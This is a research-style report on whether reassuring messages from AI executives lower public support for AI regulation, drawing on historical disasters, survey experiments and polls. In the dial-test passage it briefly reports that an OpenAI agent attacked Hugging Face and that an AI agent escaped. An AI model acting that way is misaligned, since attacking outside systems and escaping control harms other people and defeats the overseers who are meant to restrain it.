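Civil courts then considered compensation, and one held some victims 30 per cent responsible for their own deaths because they had stayed inside, L'Unione Sarda's *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence* reports. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* explains that in 2024 appeal judges rejected claims by the families of seven young victims and found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the victims. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) calls the ruling a moot point, given that experts had played down the danger.

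These rulings are weak evidence of how much the reassurance mattered overall. Suppose that, of 100 people in a neighbourhood, 40 would have stayed in bed whatever officials said, and the reassurance raised this to 50. It would then have kept ten more people in a dangerous place, which is a large effect. But each of the 50 would have only a 20 per cent chance of having stayed because of it, so a judge who looked at each death separately could rightly find the link unproven every time. De Bernardinis's conviction also does not establish that the interview led to all 29 deaths.

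The trial may have made experts less willing to speak publicly. Roger Musson of the British Geological Survey predicted that Italian volcanologists would be reluctant to comment at all the next time Vesuvius rumbled. If he was right, punishing experts for reassurances that prove wrong could leave the public with less information, including fewer warnings.

### COVID-19 and two hosts on one channel

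On February 7, 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded call, that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even a bad flu. Later that month he said publicly that the 15 known American cases would soon be close to zero. On March 19 he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", and explained that he wanted to avoid a panic. The same reasoning underlies elite panic, although a president seeking re-election also had cause to worry about the stock market.

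Nobody can isolate the effect of Trump's statements, because the whole country heard them at once, but two Fox News opinion programmes allow a comparison. Tucker Carlson began warning viewers about the virus by early February. Sean Hannity, who came on an hour later, at first said less about it and played down the threat, but by mid-March both hosts were treating it as serious. They shared a channel and much of their audience, so a difference between their viewers is less likely to reflect party politics than a difference between Fox viewers and everybody else.

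For *Opinions as Facts* (2022), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues asked older Fox viewers when they had started taking precautions such as washing their hands more often or cancelling travel. Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour five days later than other Fox viewers and eight days later than Carlson's, according to Inter Press Service. People may misremember such dates, and those who were already relaxed about the virus may have preferred Hannity.

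To deal with that second problem, Bursztyn and colleagues used two methods on infections and deaths by county. They began by comparing counties that were alike in income, age, politics and Fox News's share of the audience but differed in how much people watched Hannity relative to Carlson. That still leaves the possibility that the counties differed in some way nobody had measured. So they also used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes what people watch but has no other route to their health:

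instrument = (share of local televisions on at Hannity's hour, not counting Hannity's own viewers) × (Fox News's local popularity at other hours)

In places where people like Fox, more of them see Hannity if the local habit is to start watching television at nine, and more see Carlson if it is to start at eight, because of when the shows air. Late viewing and liking Fox might each go with habits that spread disease, so the analysis controls for each separately and uses only the combination. The method fails if counties with both traits were unusual in some other way that affected infection, which is possible but harder to imagine.

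Both methods gave estimates in the same direction. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, the 2020 version of the study, counties one standard deviation higher in relative Hannity viewing (a large but not extreme difference) had roughly 30 per cent more cases on March 14 and more than 20 per cent more deaths on March 28. The gap shrank after Hannity changed tone, which is consistent with the broadcasts having caused it. Some of the extra cases and deaths must have been among people who never watched, since viewers who skipped precautions could infect others.

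This is the strongest evidence among these cases that reassurance can delay protection, because it has a comparison group. But it concerns people's private precautions against a virus whose cases doubled every few days. Bursztyn and colleagues did not test whether Hannity's viewers wanted fewer rules. Reassurance did not hold off legislation for long once hospitals were filling up. On March 27, eight days after Trump's remark to Woodward, Congress passed and Trump signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion. By then, reassurance had already wasted time, including weeks in which the government could have bought tests and masks.

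### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Alarm can also waste money and lives. In February 1976 an army recruit died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and laboratories found a flu virus that looked related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, though it did not seem to have spread beyond the base. David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced the plan and asked Congress for $135 million.

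Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and a bill to make the government liable for injuries stalled in Congress. In early August news broke that a mysterious pneumonia had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and many feared that swine flu had arrived. Tests ruled out flu within days, but Congress still passed the bill the following week. This follows the causal chain the critics describe, in which a threat alarms the public and the alarm leads to a law, though here the alarm was false.

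More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine between October and mid-December. The government stopped the programme after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in total. The pandemic never arrived, and Sencer lost his job the next year.

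The absence of a pandemic does not by itself make the plan foolish. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review for the government, makes the more useful criticism that officials made several decisions at once. They could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited to see whether the virus spread before injecting anyone. A stockpile would have raised r_later in the earlier inequality, the share of the harm that a later response can still avert, at a fraction of the risk. Officials treated waiting as doing nothing because they feared another 1918.

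### Which cases historians choose

Reassurance delayed protection in Britain and among Hannity's viewers, and probably for some families in L'Aquila. The damage to trust is best documented for BSE, where beef sales collapsed and Britain took food safety away from the ministry that had misled people. But these cases are famous because the danger turned out to be real. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter on BSE comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 selected histories of hazards, which was unlikely to include one that officials had correctly dismissed.

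Selection of this kind can badly distort the apparent odds. Suppose officials reassure the public 100 times and are right 90 times. Historians write about eight of the ten failures, because people died, and about two of the successes. A reader of those ten histories would conclude that reassurance fails 80 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent. At L'Aquila, if the chance of a strong earthquake was about one in a thousand, officials who gave the same careless interview during 1,000 such swarms would have looked sensible and avoided trial about 999 times.

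Swine flu has the same problem in reverse. People remember it because the alarm was false, so it can't show how often alarm leads to bad policy. A fair count would need a list of official statements, both calm and alarmed, compiled before the outcomes were known. Bursztyn and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing places within one event, but that event was a severe pandemic. If the virus had been mild, Hannity's viewers would have avoided a week of unnecessary precautions.

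Selecting cases in which reassurance proved wrong distorts estimates of how often it fails much more than it distorts the evidence about how it works. The ministry's minutes show that officials avoided an inexpensive rule for the sake of a reassuring message, and the officials would have done so even if beef had turned out to be harmless.

That mechanism applies less directly to Altman than to a government. Gummer was responsible for the rules on beef, so a new rule was an admission. Altman does not write AI law and has never claimed that the risk is zero. OpenAI requested legal duties 13 months after he opposed prior approval, and the change caused him little embarrassment. A closer parallel would be a minister or regulator who told the public that the transition would be manageable and then had to explain why it needed a new law.

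## Experiments on whether reassuring messages change support for regulation

Survey experiments can show, on a small scale, what the public would have wanted if officials had kept quiet, which historical cases cannot. Researchers randomly assign people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. A control group reads nothing, or something neutral, as a baseline. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, income and politics, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts. Most such experiments on AI concern the early links of the causal chain, from message to sense of threat and from there to demand for action.

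### A speech against "misplaced fears"

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing reassurance. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 were in the control group, and the rest read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised that "misplaced fears" would not stop technological progress. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain, combined both forecasts, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

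Everyone then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64 per cent said yes. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error running from almost zero to five points. The pessimistic speech raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0.

Even that small effect is fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the speech did nothing, is 0.033 after adjusting for age, occupation and other characteristics, but a simpler test without the adjustments gives 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 10,877 respondents who said they had paid full attention, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The speech lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the United States, by 2.4 in Germany and not at all in Italy. But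 Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the American figure is poor evidence that Americans are easier to reassure.

Respondents could tick any of nine policies, and those who had read any of the speeches, including the optimistic one, were slightly more likely to choose stronger regulation of AI and social media or the break-up of big technology monopolies. The optimistic speech thus slightly increased support for some specific measures, even though it slightly reduced support for intervention in general. Perhaps reading about the subject prompted people to tick more boxes.

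Battiston and colleagues also tried to measure action. They offered respondents a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org. In the control group, 45 per cent said they would sign one, though only about 3 per cent of the whole sample did. The optimistic speech lowered the share who said they would sign by 3 points, mostly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech lowered it by 3.5 points. The pessimistic speech had increased demand for intervention the most, but it made no significant difference to this share. That is a problem for the idea that public fear would produce laws if executives stopped calming it.

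About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again, and the groups no longer differed in their views on policy. One speech is limited exposure, and an American presidential election and the fall of the German government took place between the two surveys.

The balanced speech probably resembles Altman's essay on the gentle singularity more than the optimistic speech does, since the essay predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear. The effect of the balanced speech is almost exactly the sum of the other two effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), which suggests that an essay mixing good and bad news could even increase demand for intervention. But the politician in the balanced speech promised that the government would protect workers, which Altman did not.

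### Good news about AI

Executives more often praise what AI will do than deny its dangers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effect of good news on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, or by 40 per cent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the texts cited a scientific source and half a news article. Everyone, including a control group that read nothing, then rated stricter environmental regulation for AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group's average rating was 42.

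Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Together, the positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points (p = 0.069). The news version lowered it by 6.0 points (p = 0.034), so the scientist's version must have lowered it by only about 2.5, although the two texts were nearly identical. The messenger's identity made little difference to the other outcomes, and the gap here is probably due to chance.

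These p-values also come from one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because Brodeur and colleagues had registered their prediction in advance, but it makes the p-values half what the more common two-sided tests would give. With two-sided tests, even the news version would miss the 0.05 threshold, and the negative texts, which raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, would narrowly miss it too.

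The positive texts improved people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, about five times as much as they lowered support for regulation. The negative texts worsened that opinion by 29.4 points, more than five times the change in support for regulation. A message can thus change what people believe about AI while hardly affecting the laws they want. In this case, the positive text also mentioned that AI works best alongside government policy, which may have reminded readers that governments have a role. The positive text raised support for public subsidies for AI heating and cooling systems by 15 points.

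A longer reassuring message also had no significant effect on support for regulation. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, education and public safety. Another 877 read an article of similar length about the dangers of AI in the same areas, and a control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development. The article about dangers raised the average by 0.21 points. The researchers had predicted that the reassuring article would change the rating too, and it did make readers' expectations of AI's effects more positive by 0.40 points on a similar scale.

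This experiment and the one with the politicians' speeches both suggest that bad news about AI increases demand for government action more than good news reduces it. If so, a public that hears equal amounts of both will want more regulation than one that hears neither. However, the optimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment did lower demand for intervention among respondents who had already expressed pessimism about AI and jobs, but not among others. Critics of reassuring messages should worry most about their effect on this pessimistic group.

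### Distant dates

An executive can also reassure people by implying that the disruption is a long way off. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of different forecast dates on 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts predicted machine learning and robotics could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

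*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that the forecast dates made no difference to support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group, perhaps because its forecast seemed more believable. If a distant date calmed people, that group should have been the least worried. Raemon feared that policymakers who heard "slow" would think they had plenty of time, but ordinary Americans did not react that way in this study.

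The null result rules out only fairly large effects. To compare experiments with different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary:

d = (average of the readers − average of the control group) / standard deviation

With about 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang could reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations (d), or 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The optimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, which Menon and Zhang would probably have missed.

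More important for gradualness claims, the forecasts all described the same job losses and differed only in the date. Altman's message is nearly the reverse, that superintelligence is close and life will feel normal when it comes. People might be unmoved by a date but still reassured to hear that little will change in their daily lives.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Some critics of the industry complain of the opposite, that company leaders distract the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation by talking too much about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants saw either no headlines or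 five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone and politics would not differ between groups.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests and did not appear in the third experiment. People in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

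Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment also measured support for AI governance, but the main text of their article reports only the results on distraction. Their work is still relevant to reassurance because they found that people's answers about catastrophe and about present harms vary separately. If alarm about extinction doesn't change worries about bias and jobs, reassurance about superintelligence may not change them either. For example, a parent who wants rules on chatbots because of what happened to a teenager has little reason to stop wanting them after hearing that the 2030s will be gentle.

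Organisations that campaign on AI, or advise campaigners, have reached similar conclusions. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers wanted to mobilise the public, so they did not test reassuring messages.

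In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservatives and liberals, who rated them with dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The first script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. The next script replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face, and participants found future dangers much more plausible. Most had not heard of the attack. Participants also disbelieved many claims in a "techno-optimistic" script about miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy.

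The dial tests are weak evidence about effects because they had no control group, other parts of the script changed between rounds, and Engagious did not publish the number of participants or its client's name. But the tests took place after the summer's incidents, while most of the larger experiments date from 2024. A speech about misplaced fears may work less well on people who have just learned that an AI agent escaped.

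### Hope that something will work

Optimism can also mean confidence that people can solve a serious problem, and this kind of optimism seems to increase support for regulation. Another experiment divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different article warning that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The researcher then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

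All three articles raised support for such an agency above that of the control group. The hopeful article produced the highest average, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. People sometimes cite the result as proof that hope works better than fear, but it is safer to conclude that hope did no worse. Readers who felt more fear also supported the agency more. The hopeful article probably made up for being less frightening because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work and found the article more credible than the frightening one.

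Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The frightening article raised it most, and people who felt more hope supported the pause less. Hope may therefore increase support for a moderate rule but reduce it for a drastic one. The researcher, who did the work for a master's dissertation, warned that it tested too many things without firm predictions, so these patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

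FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, used interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. It advises communicators to move away from stories of corporate interests and inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI differently. This advice fits the worry that the sense of inevitability in Altman's essay discourages people from demanding rules, although FrameWorks did not test the essay.

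### Promises that someone is already dealing with it

Experiments outside AI suggest that reassurance affects support for laws more when it offers people a substitute for those laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

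Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), explains why a company might go a little further than the law requires. Doing so signals to citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. His example is circuit breakers, which halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall sharply and may make governments less likely to tax trading.

If AI works like environmental policy, critics should worry more about the promises OpenAI made in November 2026 than about Altman's essay. The November statement asks every frontier lab to commit to shared limits on superintelligence, and industry-wide programmes had the strongest effect in the environmental research. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using new models for research would probably have less effect because it covers only one company. But the comparison with environmental policy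 may not hold. Voters know more about pollution than about capability thresholds, and Malhotra and colleagues studied activists with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation group whose members may not react like people who campaign on AI.

A weak government policy can also reduce support for a stronger one. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) studied a "nudge" that would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge lowered support for a carbon tax. The researchers think it gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect went away when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve. Supporters of AI laws could apply this by publishing what a voluntary commitment leaves out, such as who checks compliance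 and what happens to a lab that breaks it.

In two other studies, announcements that firms had changed their practices could instead increase public support for laws requiring the same practices, although the effect depended on people's politics. A company that adopts a safety test strengthens the case for a law requiring everyone to adopt it, whereas a modest programme is an alternative to a stricter law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which asked Congress for legal duties, is closer to the first case than its November statement is.

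*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a questionnaire in which people choose between pairs of proposed AI rules that differ, among other things, in whether government authorities or technology firms developed them. Their choices can show whom they trust to write the rules, but not whether hearing about a firm's own rules makes people stop asking for a law.

### Progress and gradual change

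*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether good news about climate change makes people complacent. In 2014 carbon emissions had stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and some commentators thought gloomy messages were tiring the public. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message did not make them feel more capable of solving the problem, though its defenders had hoped it would.

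The result fits the critics' argument, with two reservations. The comparison is between optimistic and pessimistic messages, so the difference could come from bad news motivating people rather than good news relaxing them. Also, wanting to help cut emissions is not the same as wanting a law that forces companies to cut them.

Research on climate attitudes also distinguishes "constructive" hope, which is associated with political engagement and support for policies, from "false" hope, such as wishful thinking, which seems to be associated with less engagement. The optimistic message about emissions described progress already made, while the hopeful article about AI catastrophe described ways to reduce a remaining danger. This difference may explain why the message weakened motivation and the article was associated with high support for an agency.

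*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) came closer to testing gradualness itself. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly over the decades. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year, a yes-or-no record of the same warming. Those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be about 0.4 standard deviations greater, because the yes-or-no data made the change look sudden.

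That effect is large compared with those in the experiments on AI, and it supports the critics' suspicion that presenting a change as gradual makes it seem less serious. A forecast that AI will improve along a smooth curve might likewise alarm people less than a list of the dates on which it first outperformed different professions, even if both are accurate. But Liu and colleagues measured how serious the change seemed. If opinions about AI follow the pattern that Brodeur and colleagues found, the effect on support for laws would be much smaller.

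### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other partly because people call all the messages "reassuring", although each gives a different reason for feeling better. The table groups the messages by reason.

| What the message tells people | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring benefits | Brodeur and colleagues; mock news articles of May 2024 | Support for regulation fell slightly in one, not clearly beyond chance, and did not change in the other |
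| AI will bring benefits and fears are misplaced | Battiston and colleagues | Demand for intervention fell by 2.6 points and recovered within about two months |
| The disruption is decades away | Menon and Zhang | No detectable change in support for policies |
| The danger is real, but people can reduce it | Articles on AI catastrophe read by 1,200 Americans | Support for a federal agency rose |
| Companies are already limiting themselves | Malhotra and colleagues | Demand for strict rules fell |
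| A gentler measure exists | Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein | Support for a carbon tax fell |
| Things are already improving | Hornsey and Fielding | Motivation was lower than after bad news |
| The change is gradual | Liu and colleagues | The change seemed less serious |
| Daily life will feel normal | None | Unknown |

People can believe that AI is beneficial and still want it regulated, just as most people think medicines are useful and still want them tested. A distant date does not make the danger any smaller, and a believable distant danger may even worry people more than an unbelievable near one. A voluntary programme, by contrast, gives people a reason to think a law is unnecessary, so it makes sense that it has a clearer effect on support for laws.

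The message that daily life will feel normal could act like any of these. Some listeners may hear it as news that AI is beneficial, and it will probably have little effect on them. Others may infer that someone competent is in charge, and it could affect them as a voluntary programme would. People who distrust technology executives may take it as a sales pitch and become more suspicious.

The experiments also asked different questions. "Should politicians intervene?" prompts people to judge politicians, while a question about an agency like the one that approves medicines concerns something familiar and specific. Abendroth-Dias, in *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, found that the choice of risk also affects who is persuaded. The project included 65 interviews with AI experts and officials, and an experiment in which 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States read about disinformation,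 job loss or online child safety. Disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than those of liberals, who already supported it more strongly.

These questions all ask whether people want regulation, not when, so none of them measures how urgently people want it. A reader whom Altman's essay persuades to wait for a licensing law would give the same answer before and after reading it. A message could therefore greatly reduce urgency without affecting most of the results so far.

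### A direct test

None of the experiments above tested whether telling people that the transition will feel normal changes what they want from lawmakers. A direct test would have to hold the forecast constant, since otherwise nobody could tell whether people reacted to the calm tone or to a weaker prediction. Everyone except a control group could read the same short forecast that AI will probably exceed the best human experts within ten years. The groups would then differ in one added sentence:

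| Group | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Control | None, and no forecast (an unrelated article instead) |
| Forecast only | A neutral sentence of similar length |
| Pace | Abilities will improve in many small steps |
| Experience | Daily life will feel much as it does now |
| Manageability | Society will adapt and keep the harm within bounds |
| Disruption | Daily life will change suddenly and be hard to recognise |

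Comparing the experience group with the forecast-only group would isolate the effect of the claim that life will feel normal. The pace and manageability groups would show whether the other parts of Altman's message have a larger effect. The control group would show whether even a calm forecast of superintelligence alarms people more than hearing nothing about it. Researchers could also attribute half the texts to an AI chief executive and half to a scientist with no stake in the industry, to test whether readers discount reassurance from people who profit from AI.

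The main outcome should be urgency, measured by asking whether Congress should pass binding rules this year, within five years, later or never. The questionnaire would also need to measure how threatened people feel and whether they support one concrete bill, and ask them to rank AI against issues such as prices and health care. Offering respondents the chance to message a member of Congress would test whether they act on their views. Battiston and colleagues' petitions suggest that such offers can produce different results from opinion questions.

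The required sample depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a d of 0.20, the formula gives 392 people per group, close to the 394 that Brodeur and colleagues calculated for their own experiment. But the reassuring speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had a d of about 0.054, which requires about 5,300 people per group. Comparing three messages with the forecast-only group increases the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this (2.39 in place of 1.96) raises the requirement to about 7,100 per group, or roughly 43,000 people for six groups.

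Asking about regulation both before and after the text would reduce the required sample. If a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the sample falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original size. That is about 3,600 people per group and 22,000 in all, about twice as many as in Battiston and colleagues' study. But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it, or guess what the researchers want. If the true effect is half as large, the experiment needs four times as many people, which is one reason to ask about urgency instead, where the effect may be larger.

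Reading one calm message is very different from years of exposure to essays and interviews. A more realistic experiment would send some participants a short, calm message every week for two months and question them again a month after the last one. It would need more participants at the start because many drop out. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up included only about a quarter of the original sample.

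The test would be harder to run on legislators' staff because there are too few of them. With 150 people in each of two groups, an experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.32 or larger, equivalent to a shift of 16 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. It would probably miss the effect of a calm essay that changed the minds of five staff members in every hundred, even though a change of that size could matter a great deal to a close vote.

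## What surveys and elections show about public alarm

Polls did not show Americans becoming less worried about AI after June 2025, when Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. On some measures worry rose, and in 2026 most Americans wanted binding rules for AI. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that calm messages from AI executives soothed the public, although no poll can show how worried people would have been if executives had said nothing.

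### Questions that pollsters repeated

A change in a question's wording can shift poll results more than a year of news does, so the most useful polls repeat the same question. The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and has hardly changed since.

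Pew asked the question from June 9 to 15, 2025, the month of Altman's essay, so that poll is a good baseline. A year later the share was two points higher. The rise may be chance, because the 2026 poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2).

| Question | Earlier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
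| Pew: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | – | 71% (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 75% (2024) | 73% | 79% |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly survey with Bentley University, contains the best evidence for the critics. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, while Altman went from asking the Senate to require licences to calling prior approval disastrous. But Pew found almost no change in concern over the same period, and many people were trying chatbots, which may have reassured them more than any executive did. In the year after Altman's essay, the share who saw more harm than good rose most of the way back. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly,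 which had been improving, slipped from 31 to 27 per cent. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 per cent.

Pollsters have also asked whether AI is developing too fast, a question closer to the gradualness claims. A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 59 per cent thought so, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent in February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found 64 per cent, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

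These results don't reliably show a rise followed by a fall, because the polls offered different answer choices. In Pew's poll, 16 per cent were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers (too fast, about right, too slow) account for nearly everybody. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's 63 per cent to 75 (63 / 84), and concern about the pace then appears to have fallen 11 points between February and September. The only safe conclusion is that a majority thought all year that AI was moving too fast. People who think so may still accept Altman's claim that progress comes in small steps, since small steps can come too quickly.

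Most American voters seem to expect AI to change their lives. In a February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters by Change Research, 70 per cent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different over the next five years. Forty-three per cent expected a change for the worse and 25 per cent a change for the better (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Three months before the poll, OpenAI had predicted that daily life would feel surprisingly constant.

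### Support for rules

Support for regulation was high before the essay and stayed high. In March 2025, Change Research found that a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. In its April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters, most again chose the rules, this time even if that meant giving up the lead in AI to China. The two questions are worded too differently to measure a change in support, but a collapse would still have been visible.

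The AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on advanced AI to inform policymakers, tested how much wording matters by asking 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found support ranging from 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 per cent for mandatory safety standards. The 78 per cent came from a forced choice between an option that named the dangers standards would address, including bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, and one that left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Voters also preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent, so they still wanted a law despite the voluntary commitments companies had made by then.

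The range of 59 to 78 reflects differences in the policies described as well as in the wording of the questions. The institute made a cleaner comparison by offering voters the same local ban on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, against two different alternatives. The ban was chosen by 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and by 38 per cent when it was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. A campaigner could quote either number as the share of Americans who want to ban data centres.

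The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, and its results for smaller groups should be read with particular caution. It found voters under 35 the least worried, with 41 per cent more concerned than excited, compared with 56 per cent of all voters. Gallup found adults under 30 more negative than adults overall, with 47 per cent seeing more harm than good, compared with 39 per cent. The questions and age bands differ, but the two polls give opposite impressions of whether young Americans are calm about AI.

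People outside the United States also want AI safety rules. The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals covering AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. That gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gap between proposals for government control and proposals for company control. In China the preference for safety was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.072).

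Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, which fits the critics' causal chain, though a correlation cannot show that the worry came first. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, though critics might have expected people who trust the firms to see less need for rules.

All of these questions measure whether people want rules, but very few measure how urgent they think regulation is. The most direct one comes from a May 2026 Fox News poll, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40 per cent of registered voters chose "extremely" and 37 per cent "very". That is a high level of urgency a year after Altman's essay, but without a matching figure from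 early 2025 we can't tell whether it had risen or fallen.

### Strong opinions about a minor issue

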